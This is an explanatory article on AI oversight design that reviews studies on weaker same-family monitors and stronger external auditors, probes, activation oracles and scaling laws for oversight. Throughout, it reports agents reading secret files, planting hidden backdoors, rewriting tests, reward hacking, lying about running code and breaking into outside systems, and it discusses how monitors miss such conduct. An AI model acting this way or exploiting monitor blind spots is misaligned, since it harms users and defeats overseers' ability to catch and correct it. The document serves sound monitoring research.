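# Pairing a weaker model of the same family as internal observer with a stronger external auditor

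## What the design is and how monitors are scored

AI agents are language models that work through tasks in many steps, running commands, editing files and browsing the web, often for hours with nobody reading along. Developers therefore use other AI models, called monitors, to review what an agent (the target) does and raise an alarm when something looks wrong. By December 2026 it was common for a language model to review an agent's actions, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it acts) or both, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which an overseer can tell, from actions, outputs and other evidence, what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. The primer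 adds that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

Some designs use two monitors, an internal observer and an external auditor. For example, a company might let a strong coding agent work on its software. The internal observer is a smaller model from the agent's own developer. It reads the transcript of every run, which records the agent's instructions, words and actions. It may also have access to the agent's activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. The external auditor is a stronger model from a different developer. It audits some of the runs, perhaps the ones that the observer flagged plus a random sample.

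A small pilot, *Can weak AI watch strong AI*, resembles the observer half of this design. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked through 20 programming tasks, and a set of mostly open-weight monitors, along with Sonnet's smaller sibling Claude Haiku 4.5, read the records. Haiku flagged four of the eight bad runs in the results: the three in which the agent read secret files without need and the one in which it cheated on the tests. It missed all four in which the agent built a hidden way into the program. Llama 3.3 70B, an unrelated model from Meta, flagged and missed the same runs. Eight runs are far too few to draw conclusions about sibling monitors, and the pilot had no second, stronger model to audit the verdicts.

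The company's design pairs an observer that is weaker than the target, from the same model family and inside the system with an auditor that is stronger, from a different family and outside the system. Because the two monitors differ in strength, kinship and position, it is hard to tell which difference explains a result. If the auditor catches a run that the observer passed, this may be because it is more capable, because it lacks a blind spot that the observer shares with the agent, or because it had different records to work from.

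### Strength

Researchers use general measures of a model's strength. The nonprofit evaluator METR uses time horizon, which is roughly the length of the software tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a human. In METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), monitors with longer time horizons caught more, and agents with longer time horizons evaded monitors more often. But general strength only roughly predicts how well a model monitors. In the 20-task pilot, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 flagged three of the four hidden entrances that the 70-billion-parameter Llama missed.

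A weaker monitor watching a stronger target is a case of scalable oversight, which *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) defines as the process by which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. This matters because people will also be the weaker party if AI systems surpass them, and an overseer who cannot follow the work may not recognise what is wrong with it. A weaker overseer may still succeed, because spotting a bad action can be easier than carrying it out unnoticed, and the overseer can spend more effort on the question. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a weak monitor did better against a strong agent when given more computation for reasoning. Engels and colleagues also study a chain in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next.

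In the two-monitor design, only the observer has this problem, as long as a stronger auditor exists. The developer of the world's strongest model cannot buy a stronger auditor elsewhere. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), one frontier agent usually monitors another today. The capability gap in either direction is then much smaller than the words "weaker" and "stronger" suggest.

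### Kinship

"Same family" has at least four meanings, and they are not equally close.

The target's closest relative is a second copy with the same weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and a monitor's instructions. There is almost no capability gap between the two. A smaller sibling, such as Haiku beside Sonnet, has different weights but comes from the same developer and period, and probably shares much of the training data and method. An earlier generation is a predecessor from the same developer. METR's experiments used GPT-4o and GPT-5 both as agents and as monitors, so GPT-4o monitoring GPT-5's runs is an example. In the loosest sense, "same family" means only that the models have the same developer, and an outsider does not know how much training they have in common.

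Some pairs fall between these. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 were trained from the same base model, but only R1 reasons at length before it answers. A distilled model, which learns from another model's outputs, can resemble that model even when used in a quite different setting. The family name is a poor measure of what matters for oversight, which is how much the two models share that could make them fail together. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes counting the shared parts instead. The paper uses "substrate" to cover the underlying model, its fine-tuning and alignment data, its tools, its safety filters and its hosting. By this definition, two agents from different vendors can partly share a substrate if both run behind the same software for connecting to tools.

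Experimenters can vary kinship by swapping the monitor. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a study of systems that turn a model's activations into readable text, did this as a side check. Its main monitor came from a different family than the model that had paraphrased some of the test material, because language models tend to favour their own text. The experimenters then repeated the test with a monitor from the paraphrasing model's family. The score, where 1 is perfect discrimination, fell from 0.999 to 0.988 on ordinary transcripts and from 0.615 to 0.605 on text derived from activations. These drops are small, and because the whole monitor was replaced, a difference in strength could explain them as easily as kinship could.

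### Position, and two meanings of "external"

A monitor's position means what it can read and when. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, divides oversight into auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in operation and investigating incidents afterwards. An internal observer works at the middle stage and may be able to stop a run in progress. An external auditor can work at any stage, but in the company's case it starts after the run ends and depends on the records others give it.

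An external auditor can be a model from another company, an independent institution, or both. METR, an institution independent of OpenAI, used an OpenAI model to help investigate an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR had about 1,300 transcripts to read, some of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long, so it gave much of the reading to the model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, quote METR's warning that this model would "often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reviewing. They leave open whether a company's model can faithfully audit another model from the same company.

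In the opposite case, a developer runs a competitor's model as a monitor on its own servers, so the model is independent but the institution running it is not. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal controls on agents, treats independence of the model and of the institution as separate requirements. Under the proposal, a learned checker may have to run on a different model from the agent's, and a further check takes place outside the organisation that deploys the agent.

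An independent institution can also work from inside an AI company. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research, a safety research organisation, announced that six of its people would spend four months within OpenAI under agreed limits on access. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) records that leading companies have promised outside evaluators access like an employee's.

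Ghanem and Al-Bander grade audits from 0 to 3 on three scales: who controls the auditor, how much substrate the auditor shares with the audited system, and whether anyone could have tampered with the evidence. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. This rule is harsh, but it puts the weakness in the right place, because METR's independence as an institution could not make up for its choice of reader.

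### Scoring a monitor

Detection rate and false-alarm rate describe most of a monitor's performance. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 runs and misbehaves in 20 of them. A monitor flags 16 of the 20 bad runs, a detection rate of 80%, and 49 of the 980 innocent ones, a false-alarm rate of 5%. This means 49 of the monitor's 65 alarms are false. When misbehaviour is rare, most alarms will be false even from a good monitor, and someone has to read them all.

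Plain accuracy hides this, because a monitor that never flags anything is right about 98% of these runs. Balanced accuracy corrects for it by averaging the detection rate with the share of innocent runs that the monitor lets through. The monitor above gets (80% + 95%) / 2 = 87.5%, and the one that never flags gets 50%, the same as a coin toss. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test set for monitors, reports the two kinds of error separately, as a miss rate (100% minus the detection rate) and a false-alarm rate, since misses reduce safety and false alarms create extra work.

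Most monitors give a suspicion score rather than a yes or no, and the operator picks the threshold above which a run is flagged. AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold, is the chance that a random bad run scores higher than a random innocent one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose three bad runs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and three innocent runs score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The bad run scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. With a threshold of 0.55, this monitor catches two of the three bad runs and raises no false alarms. With a threshold of 0.25, it catches all three but also flags one innocent run.

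An operator uses a single threshold, but AUROC averages over all of them, so a monitor's AUROC can fall while its performance at the chosen threshold improves. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a change in how the experimenters trained a monitor lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918. Yet at a threshold meant to hold false alarms to 10%, detection rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. The experimenters had already looked at the test results by then, and a similar attempt at a 5% limit failed badly, so the change is not a reliable way to improve a monitor. The example is still a good reason to ask for the detection rate at a stated false-alarm rate.

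METR gave its agents a main task and a hidden side task, and each monitor scored every run from 0 to 1. METR then set the threshold so that the monitor flagged 5% of the innocent runs. For one pairing with GPT-5 as monitor, the threshold was 0.12, so the scores should not be read as literal probabilities. METR's main figure, "percent uncaught", is the share of all runs in which the agent finished the side task and the monitor failed to flag it. This figure depends on both the agent's ability to finish the side task and the monitor's ability to catch it. If an agent finishes the side task in 60 of 100 runs and the monitor flags 45 of those, 15% go uncaught. If a more able agent finishes it in 80 runs and the monitor still catches three in four, 20% go uncaught.

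All these measures depend on the runs being labelled correctly. In the 20-task pilot, Haiku appeared to raise false alarms on 58% of the clean runs. The experimenter read Haiku's explanations and found that it had noticed a real problem. Some of the tests were faulty, and Sonnet had rewritten the tests instead of working on its own code. Relabelling those runs reduced the false-alarm rate almost to zero.

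### Why use two monitors, and has anyone tested the pair?

The most practical reason to use a weaker model as the observer is cost. METR spent roughly $400,000 on model usage for the Hugging Face investigation alone, and *AutoMonitor-Bench* concentrates on models priced below $10 per million output tokens because monitoring in real use is expensive. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) dropped two of its five candidate monitors, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, because they were too expensive. But if the cheaper observer passes a bad run, that run may never reach the more expensive auditor.

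Using an internal observer from the same family can also help with access, because a developer can show its own model reasoning that it withholds from others. For example, at OpenAI's request, METR used only OpenAI monitors on the transcripts that included GPT-5's reasoning. But this access depends on the developer's permission, so a developer could also choose an unrelated model as the internal observer.

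The case for trusting a weaker model as a monitor is that it is less able to carry out a deception of its own. But a model from the same family as the target may have picked up the same bad tendencies in training. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) note that developers often build monitors from their own internal models. They have evaluators test whether a monitor is trustworthy separately from whether it covers every deployment and whether it is capable enough.

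The argument for using an external auditor is that it is independent, so it should make its mistakes on different runs from the internal observer. Ghanem and Al-Bander themselves raise the objection that reviewers with nothing in common still tend to miss the same hard cases.

No known study tests a weaker model of the same family as internal observer together with a stronger external auditor and compares the pair with each monitor alone. The closest is *How does information access affect LLM monitors*, in which a weaker model picks out the relevant parts of a long record and a stronger model judges the much shorter extract. Together they strongly outperformed the weaker model alone, and the weaker model did most of the computation, which is encouraging for the cost of running a pair. But the two models produce a single verdict, so the experiment cannot show what a second, separate opinion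 adds.

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that a related arrangement, an internal audit team using a second agent from the same family and the provider's own logs, would reveal 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. The figure depends on their unmeasured assumptions that 90% of the second agent's misses have a cause it shares with the first agent, and that the internal team reports a fault 60% of the time. The experimental evidence on model strength, shared family and internal or external position comes from separate studies, with different agents and different kinds of misbehaviour.

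## What an observer inside the system can see

A monitor can judge only the evidence that reaches it. Evidence about an agent comes in layers, each usually available to fewer people than the last.

| Layer | What it contains | Who normally has it |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | The answer, document or code that the target hands over | The user, the organisation using the target, and the developer |
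| Actions | Commands, tool calls, edited files and their results | The developer, and the organisation using the target if it keeps full logs |
| Chain of thought | The reasoning that the target writes before it answers or acts | The developer, which may withhold it from customers and auditors |
| Activations | The numbers computed inside the target as it works | Whoever runs the model on their own machines |
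| Shared weights | The means to run the target again and put questions to it | Whoever holds the weights |

Lim (2026), in *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax*, works out what oversight is possible for an organisation that rents a model through an API, a connection to the vendor's servers. The customer can monitor outputs and tool calls if its logs are complete, but it usually cannot monitor activations, because the vendor holds them along with the weights. Lim adds that a monitor that flags a dangerous command after it has run is only auditing. To prevent the harm, the customer needs its own gateway, software that every action must pass through before it takes effect.

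A company might use a smaller model from the same family to observe its coding agent. If the company rents the agent, the observer probably sees the same outputs and actions that the company could send to an outside auditor. An observer can read the agent's activations only if the developer runs the observer or the agent's weights are open.

Access to the target's weights is more useful than a stored record. An observer with the weights can recompute the activations of a past run by feeding the exact transcript back through the model. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* Their monitors performed almost as well as monitors trained on the live activations. The observer can also change the prompt and see whether the target behaves differently.

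### Two ways to read activations

A probe is a small classifier that turns a model's activations into a score for one fixed question, such as whether a response is unsafe. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each of thousands of activations by a learned weight, then adds up the results and a constant. With just three activations of 0.2, 1.5 and −0.4, weights of 1, 2 and 0.5, and a constant of −2, the total is 0.2 + 3.0 − 0.2 − 2.0 = 1.0. The logistic formula, 1 / (1 + e^(−1.0)), converts this to a probability of about 0.73.

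To train a probe, a developer collects runs, labels the bad ones, chooses a layer of the model to read from and fits the probe's weights. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) did this for six models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, using a separate safety model to label the six models' responses as safe or unsafe. Linear probes reached an AUROC of 0.965 on one set of prompts and 0.886 on another.

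Probes take little compute to run, because the target has already computed the activations and the probe only takes a weighted sum of them. OpenAI uses probes as a first layer of monitoring. Most of the effort goes into developing them. A probe's weights are fitted to one model's activations, so a new model may need fresh labels, a different choice of layer, and new fitting and validation. Even an update to the same model can make an existing probe worse.

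Bakker and Louizos reduce this work by describing each example by its distance from a fixed set of reference texts. They run the same 300 or 600 texts through every model and measure the angle between each text's activations and those of the example. A probe trained on these angles in one model can then be used on a model of a different size with no new labels. On average, transferred probes kept at least 85% of their AUROC above chance, so a probe that scored 0.90 on its own model would score about 0.84 on the next. Results varied widely between tasks. When the probe had to predict the correct answer to two-option questions, its AUROC barely changed on one general knowledge test (0.962 to 0.959) but fell from 0.891 to 0.725 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. The method saves labour but doesn't give an outsider access to the new model's activations, which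 the probe still needs.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), the oracle is a copy of the target with a small trained add-on. It receives the target's activations in its matching layers, then answers a question such as "Did the assistant lie?" An oracle is more flexible than a probe, but it can make up a plausible answer, and it works only from the activations it receives.

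### An observer built into the target

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* takes inside access to its limit by training the target, the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B, to monitor itself. Chat models mark each turn of a conversation as belonging to the system, the user or the assistant. The experimenters added a role for questions about the assistant and an observer role that answers them. The observer can answer at any point in a conversation, predicting what the assistant will do or explaining what it has done. The assistant does not see these answers.

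Because both roles run on the same weights, the observer has access to the whole computation behind the assistant's response. The experimenters kept the roles separate so that they could reward the observer for accuracy alone. An assistant is trained with other aims and may not report its own misbehaviour. In one example, the assistant claimed to have run code that it had not run, and repeated the claim when the user asked. The observer reported that the claim was false.

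Training began with 49,900 supervised examples, split evenly between two tasks:

- **Behaviour prediction.** The observer sees a user's prompt and predicts something about the reply, such as the phrase it will open with. To write the correct answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 looked at five replies that the assistant had actually given.
- **Hidden traits.** The experimenters secretly told the assistant to adopt a trait, such as the tone of a disappointed museum educator. The observer sees the conversation without that instruction and answers questions about the assistant's conduct.

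The labels for the hidden traits contained errors. In 15.2% of the hidden-trait examples, the answer quoted a reply other than the one it was supposed to describe.

The observer was then trained with reinforcement learning, in which it reasoned before answering and earned a reward for being right. Some questions asked how often the assistant would show a certain behaviour if the prompt changed in a stated way. The reward was 1 − (p − y)², where p is the observer's estimate and y is the rate measured by running the changed prompt ten times, slightly adjusted to avoid values of exactly 0 or 1. If the behaviour appeared in two of the ten runs, an estimate of 20% earned almost the full reward and an estimate of 90% earned about 0.55. Other questions were multiple choice, and their wrong options described how four other models had answered the same prompt, so general knowledge of how chatbots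 behave was not enough to choose correctly.

This training could also have changed the assistant. To prevent that, the experimenters used on-policy distillation: the model wrote responses as the assistant, and training pulled its word probabilities back towards those of the original model. Scores on standard tests moved by at most 5.6 percentage points, some up and some down. The assistant's behaviour was less stable. Its answers became shorter, and when the experimenters sampled new responses to 120 of the training prompts, only 70% of the behaviour-prediction labels and 34% of the hidden-trait labels still fitted. Some mismatch was inevitable, since each hidden-trait label described one particular response.

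### How well the observer did

The experimenters tested the observer on five kinds of misbehaviour that it had not trained on:

- **Sycophancy (1,500 cases).** A user describes a moral dilemma and gives an opinion. Did the opinion change the assistant's verdict?
- **Lies under harm pressure (146).** The user attaches a harmful purpose to a biology or chemistry question. Did the assistant give an answer it did not believe?
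- **Reward hacking (40).** The assistant faces coding tests that no honest solution can pass. Is its next action a form of cheating?
- **WeirdChat (400).** The assistant may have claimed to be human, or to have run code that it never ran. Did it lie?
- **Value leakage (262).** The assistant estimates a quantity, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. Would its estimates shift if a donation to a good or bad cause depended on them?

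The experimenters established the ground truth for sycophancy, harm pressure and value leakage by running the assistant many times with and without the added pressure. None of the monitors reasoned before answering, and their AUROCs were averaged over the five tests.

| Monitor | Has the target's weights or activations? | Trained on data about the target? | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer role | Yes | Yes | 0.907 |
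| Assistant given similar training, with no separate role | Yes | Yes | 0.877 |
| Assistant trained for general honesty | Yes | No | 0.864 |
| External transcript monitor (GLM-5.3) | No | No | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | Yes | Yes, on other data | 0.796 |
| Target reading the transcript as plain text | Yes | No | 0.793 |
| Direct questioning of the assistant | Yes | No | 0.776 |
| Inkling-Small | No | Yes | 0.684 |
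| Nemotron 3 Super | No | Yes | 0.647 |

Even with access to its own weights, the target without extra training judged its own conduct less well than GLM-5.3, a much larger model that saw only the text. General honesty training, which used another model's responses and taught the assistant nothing specific about itself, accounts for about two-thirds of the performance gap between direct questioning and the observer. Much of the gain may therefore come from getting the model to report what it can already work out.

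Reinforcement learning added little to the observer's best score of 0.907, because supervised training on the even mix of tasks had already reached about 0.904. It helped more when the observer reasoned before answering, raising the mean AUROC from 0.719 to 0.823, but this only matched GLM-5.3's 0.822. The paper suggests that the answer format may have caused most of the observer's drop from 0.907 to 0.823. A monitor that reasons has to state a single rounded probability, whereas without reasoning, the score comes from finer-grained probabilities read directly from the model. GLM-5.3's score barely fell after the same switch, so the format explains the observer's drop only if reasoning helped GLM-5.3 enough to offset the format's effect.

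A 27-billion-parameter model with inside access matched a much larger model without it, which shows that access is an advantage separate from capability. In a two-monitor design, a generally weak observer could therefore still add something to a strong auditor, provided it really has inside access.

The advantage of access was clearest before the assistant had written anything. In a separate test, each monitor saw only the user's prompt and answered multiple-choice questions about the coming reply. The activation oracle got 71% right, the observer 63% and GLM-5.3 48%.

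Training the observer also made the assistant easier for other monitors to judge, though the paper could not establish why. On new transcripts from the retrained assistant, the score for direct questioning rose from 0.776 to 0.892, close to the observer's 0.899. GLM-5.3's score rose only from 0.828 to 0.848, so an external auditor would gain little from the change.

### Why the trained outsiders scored so low

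Inkling-Small and Nemotron 3 Super are both larger than the target, and they trained on the same data as the observer. The paper takes their low scores as evidence for privileged access, meaning that a model can use information about itself that other models do not have. But both also scored far below GLM-5.3, which had no special training and no access either. Lack of access cannot explain that. The results for each test, using each outside model's best run in the appendix, are more informative:

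| Test | Observer | Inkling-Small | Nemotron 3 Super |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.863 | 0.615 | 0.607 |
| Lies under harm pressure | 0.814 | 0.851 | 0.647 |
| Reward hacking | 0.985 | 0.550 | 0.775 |
| WeirdChat | 0.984 | 0.627 | 0.562 |
| Value leakage | 0.890 | 0.673 | 0.645 |
| Mean | 0.907 | 0.663 | 0.647 |

(The main text gives Inkling-Small a mean of 0.684, which none of the runs in the appendix reaches.)

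The outside models scored close to chance on WeirdChat, where GLM-5.3 scored 0.995. An observer can tell that a chatbot is lying when it claims to be a human player of an online game without seeing its activations, so the outside models probably had trouble with the answer format. Each score came from the probability that a model gave to answers such as "yes" and "no" after a fixed opening. Inkling-Small splits some of these answers into two tokens, and on half of the value-leakage test it never put enough probability on the permitted answers to pass the study's check.

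As a rough correction, if Inkling-Small had matched GLM-5.3 on WeirdChat and matched the observer on reward hacking, its mean would have been 0.824, almost the same as GLM-5.3's. The observer's lead over Inkling-Small would then be about 0.08 instead of 0.24.

The observer's remaining lead comes from the sycophancy and value leakage tests. In both, the right answer depends on what this particular assistant would have done with a different prompt, and the transcript contains little evidence of that. The harm-pressure test also depends on the assistant's usual answer, but a monitor that knows chemistry can notice a suspicious mistake. Inkling-Small did better than the observer on that test. This suggests that in the two-monitor design, inside access is most useful for finding hidden influences on a decision and less useful for finding misconduct that shows in the text.

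The study is also limited to one target, whose transcripts mostly contain no written reasoning, so it does not compare the observer with a monitor that reads a chain of thought. It did not test models trained to hide a goal, and the reward-hacking result rests on only 40 cases. The paper also warns that an assistant that became misaligned in training might pass its faults to the observer, since training the observer changed the assistant. This danger is separate from any leniency that models show towards their own actions. The paper advises developers not to train the assistant on the observer's reports, because the assistant could learn to evade the observer.

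### What a smaller sibling lacks

The observer in this study is the target model itself in a second role, not a weaker model from the same family, so there is no capability gap. A weaker model could not continue the target's computation, because its weights are different. Unless someone gives it the target's activations, it has no more access to that computation than GLM-5.3 does. It may still understand the target better than an unrelated model would, depending on where a model's advantage in judging itself comes from.

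One possible source is the original computation, the activations from the run itself. Oldfield and colleagues isolated its effect by training monitors that used the target's own weights to predict whether a hint or an injected instruction had changed the target's answer. They gave some monitors an altered version of the run. In one version, they pasted the whole conversation, word for word, into a single user message, which kept the text but changed the activations. Monitors with the original computation did best, but by no more than 0.014 AUROC over the strongest alternative. With Qwen3-14B as the target, for example, they scored 0.96, against 0.95 for the pasted conversation and 0.88 for a paraphrase. The original computation was noticeably more useful when paraphrasing the prompt changed the target's behaviour. In most cases, though, monitors with the target's weights and an exact transcript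 did nearly as well.

The weights are the other possible source. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than another model can. They trained Llama 3.1 70B on about 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, then trained GPT-4o, a stronger model, on the behaviour of the trained Llama. The questions were about small details, such as the second character of the answer Llama would give to a certain prompt. On new tasks, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. When the roles were reversed, GPT-4o was correct 49.4% of the time and Llama 36.6%, so a difference in strength cannot explain both results. More training examples did not close the gap.

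The advantage disappeared on tasks closer to oversight. Llama correctly predicted whether it would give in to a user's pressure 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o correctly predicted Llama's behavior 76.5% of the time. The models also failed to predict features of long responses, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. The result on user pressure seems to conflict with the introspective oversight study, in which sycophancy was one of the observer's best results relative to the other monitors. One difference is that the observer reviewed an answer the assistant had already given, while Llama had to predict its answer in advance.

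Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, found no consistent advantage for models predicting their own behavior either. They trained models to estimate how likely a change in the prompt was to flip an answer. A Qwen model did this better for Llama than Llama did for itself, although an own-model advantage did appear between Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They conclude that general capability matters at least as much as being the model whose behavior is predicted. The type of question may explain some of the disagreement between findings. A misleading hint tends to sway many models, so a capable outsider can guess its effect, but the second character of an answer is specific to one model.

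The evidence from explanations is more favourable. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) replaced a model's explanation of its answer with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. In every family tested, the model's own explanation was the better guide to its behaviour. The comparison did not include explanations from other models in the same family, so it doesn't show how well those would do.

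*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) cautions that when one model predicts itself better than another model does, the cause may be differences between the two models rather than an ability to introspect. If so, a monitor that closely resembles the target should share some of the advantage, even without access to the run.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They trained several models to describe features inside Llama-3.1-8B, where a feature is a pattern of activations that responds to a certain kind of input, such as city names. Llama-3-8B, which has the same architecture and very similar training, scored 77.0 out of 100, about the same as the target model's 76.2. The unrelated Qwen3-8B scored 70.3.

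Llama-3.1-70B is from the same generation as the target and nearly nine times its size, but it scored only 63.9. Its activations differ in size from the target's, so the experimenters had to add a layer to translate between them. Training that layer beforehand raised the score to 74.1. On a harder test with complete activations, the 70B model reached only 33.8, compared with 49.7 for the target and 49.3 for the near-twin. In general, models explained the target better when their activations were more similar to the target's. Skill can outweigh similarity, though, as a version of Gemma-2-9B with extra training in following instructions explained Gemma-2-9B better than Gemma-2-9B explained itself.

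These results show that belonging to the same family is a poor guide to whether a model has inside access. A smaller sibling would probably face the same size mismatch as the 70B model, without its greater capability. But Li and colleagues did not test a smaller sibling, and both trained outsiders in the introspective oversight study came from other families. We therefore don't know whether a small Qwen model trained on the same data would do much better than those outsiders.

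A developer could instead give the sibling some of the information it lacks. Oldfield and colleagues found that the gap between the scores the target gave to its two possible answers predicted, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96, whether the hint or injected instruction had changed its choice. A developer could pass such a number to an internal observer or an external auditor without revealing the weights. However, those targets had to choose between two one-word answers, and a coding agent that works for hours produces no such single gap.

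## A mathematical model of the gap between monitor and target

A monitor can catch a target stronger than itself, but its chances fall as the capability gap grows. Engels and colleagues estimate how fast they fall with a mathematical model adapted from one used in chess. It gives the probability that oversight succeeds for a given capability gap, and it extends to chains in which each overseer is somewhat stronger than the last.

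### Oversight as a game between unequal players

The target, which the paper calls Houdini, tries to get away with something, and the overseer, called the Guard, tries to prevent it. The Guard is usually the less capable player. Up to 14 language models played each game in both roles, and the experimenters recorded how often each overseer beat each target.

From these results they calculated Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Each model received one rating as an overseer and another as a target, since a model may be better at one role than the other. The overseer's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two players' ratings:

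P = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

Here, the gap is the target's rating minus the overseer's. If the gap is 0, then 10^0 = 1 and the overseer wins half the time. With a gap of 200, 10^0.5 is about 3.16, so P = 1/4.16, or 24%. With a gap of 400, P = 1/11, or 9.1%. A negative gap favours the overseer, which has a 91% chance of winning when it leads by 400 points. The numbers 10 and 400 are chess conventions.

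### From general ability to skill at oversight

The gap in the formula is a gap in skill at one particular game. To connect it to general ability, Engels and colleagues used scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. They propose that skill depends on general ability in three stages:

- **Floor.** Below some level of general ability, a model cannot play the game at all, and small improvements make no difference. A toddler loses every game of chess.
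- **Slope.** Above that level, each extra point of general ability adds a fixed number of points of skill.
- **Ceiling.** Beyond a second level, further ability adds nothing. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, however clever they are otherwise.

All three stages appeared in a simple test game, in which players take turns counting towards 21 and whoever says "21" wins. The models wrote programs to play it, and the programs stopped improving once the models found the winning strategy.

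The slope determines how much a gap in general ability affects the overseer's chance of winning. Suppose that the slope is 0.25 in both roles, so skill rises by a quarter of a point for every point of general ability, and that equally able players are evenly matched. A 400-point gap in general ability then becomes a skill gap of 0.25 × 400 = 100 points, and the weaker overseer wins 36% of the time. With a slope of 1, it would win only 9.1% of the time.

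The game may also favour one side. If the overseer has a head start of 150 points in the same example, the skill gap becomes 100 − 150 = −50, and the weaker overseer wins 57% of the time. The paper therefore recommends oversight tasks that favour the overseer at equal ability, and in which extra ability helps the overseer more than the target.

A gap of 400 points in general score is large. On a 2026 leaderboard from Arena, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 1506 and OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b scored 1317, a difference of 189. In a game that favors neither side, the smaller model would have a 25% chance of winning with a slope of 1, or 43% with a slope of 0.25. A developer choosing an observer therefore needs to know the slope for its own monitoring task as well as the difference in general scores.

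### The four games

The experimenters measured the slopes in four games and used them to predict how often oversight would succeed at a general gap of 400.

| Game | The overseer's task | What greater general ability did | Predicted success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers discuss and vote on which of the six players is secretly the Mafia | Helped both sides, overseers more | 13.5% |
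| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters has the right answer | Helped the judge but not the debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer decides whether a program contains a deliberately hidden flaw | Helped both sides, targets more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping in a written simulation | Helped overseers, with little effect on targets | 9.4% |

The 51.7% predicted for Debate is only 1.7 percentage points better than guessing, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. The results for the other three games are much lower, but a random player almost never wins those games. The debaters' scores were flat because they argue against each other, so greater persuasiveness helps both the false side and the true side.

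The predictions also go beyond the data. The tested models ranged from 1103 to 1377 on Chatbot Arena, a span of 274 points, so a gap of 400 requires at least one model outside that range. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest targets barely exceeded a 50% success rate against the weakest overseers. The 10.0% figure comes from extending the fitted lines to a more capable target.

That extension may be too pessimistic about the reviewer. Stronger targets did better at Backdoor Code because they more often produced a hidden flaw that worked. Overseers were no worse at spotting working flaws written by stronger models. The rate at which a target produces working flaws cannot exceed 100%, but the prediction puts no ceiling on skill.

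### Chains of overseers

Nested oversight divides a large gap into smaller steps, with each newly trusted model overseeing the next, up to the target. Every step must succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

Engels and colleagues calculate this product for every number of steps from 1 to 20 and choose the number that gives the highest product. The table below applies their formula to three made-up cases, all with a slope of 1 for both roles. "Head start" means the overseer's advantage in skill over a target of equal general ability.

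| Steps | Gap 400, no head start | Gap 400, head start 300 | Gap 1,000, head start 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 36.0% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 41.0% | 5.8% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 37.8% | 9.2% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 33.3% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 28.9% | 10.7% |

In the middle column, two steps split the gap of 400 into two gaps of 200. The overseer's head start of 300 reduces each to −100, which gives it a 64% chance of success per step and a 0.64 × 0.64 = 41% chance overall. Adding steps makes each game easier but also adds chances to fail. Without a head start, the overseer is more likely to lose than win at every step, so it does better facing the target directly. With a gap of 1,000, a chain raises the chance of success sixfold, but only to about 10%.

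The predicted success rates for the four games already reflect the best number of steps. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, that number grows with the gap. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best for a middle range of gaps and one step is best for large ones. Engels and colleagues find that in every game except Debate, the success rate falls to almost zero beyond a gap of about 1,000, regardless of the number of steps.

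The company's two-monitor design has no intermediate model between the weak observer and the target, so the observer has to cover the whole gap in one step. Under the mathematical model, it can do no better than the predicted rates for that gap and may do worse. Adding a mid-sized sibling that also reads the transcripts would create a chain only if the smaller model had first established that the sibling could be trusted. Otherwise, the sibling would be another monitor.

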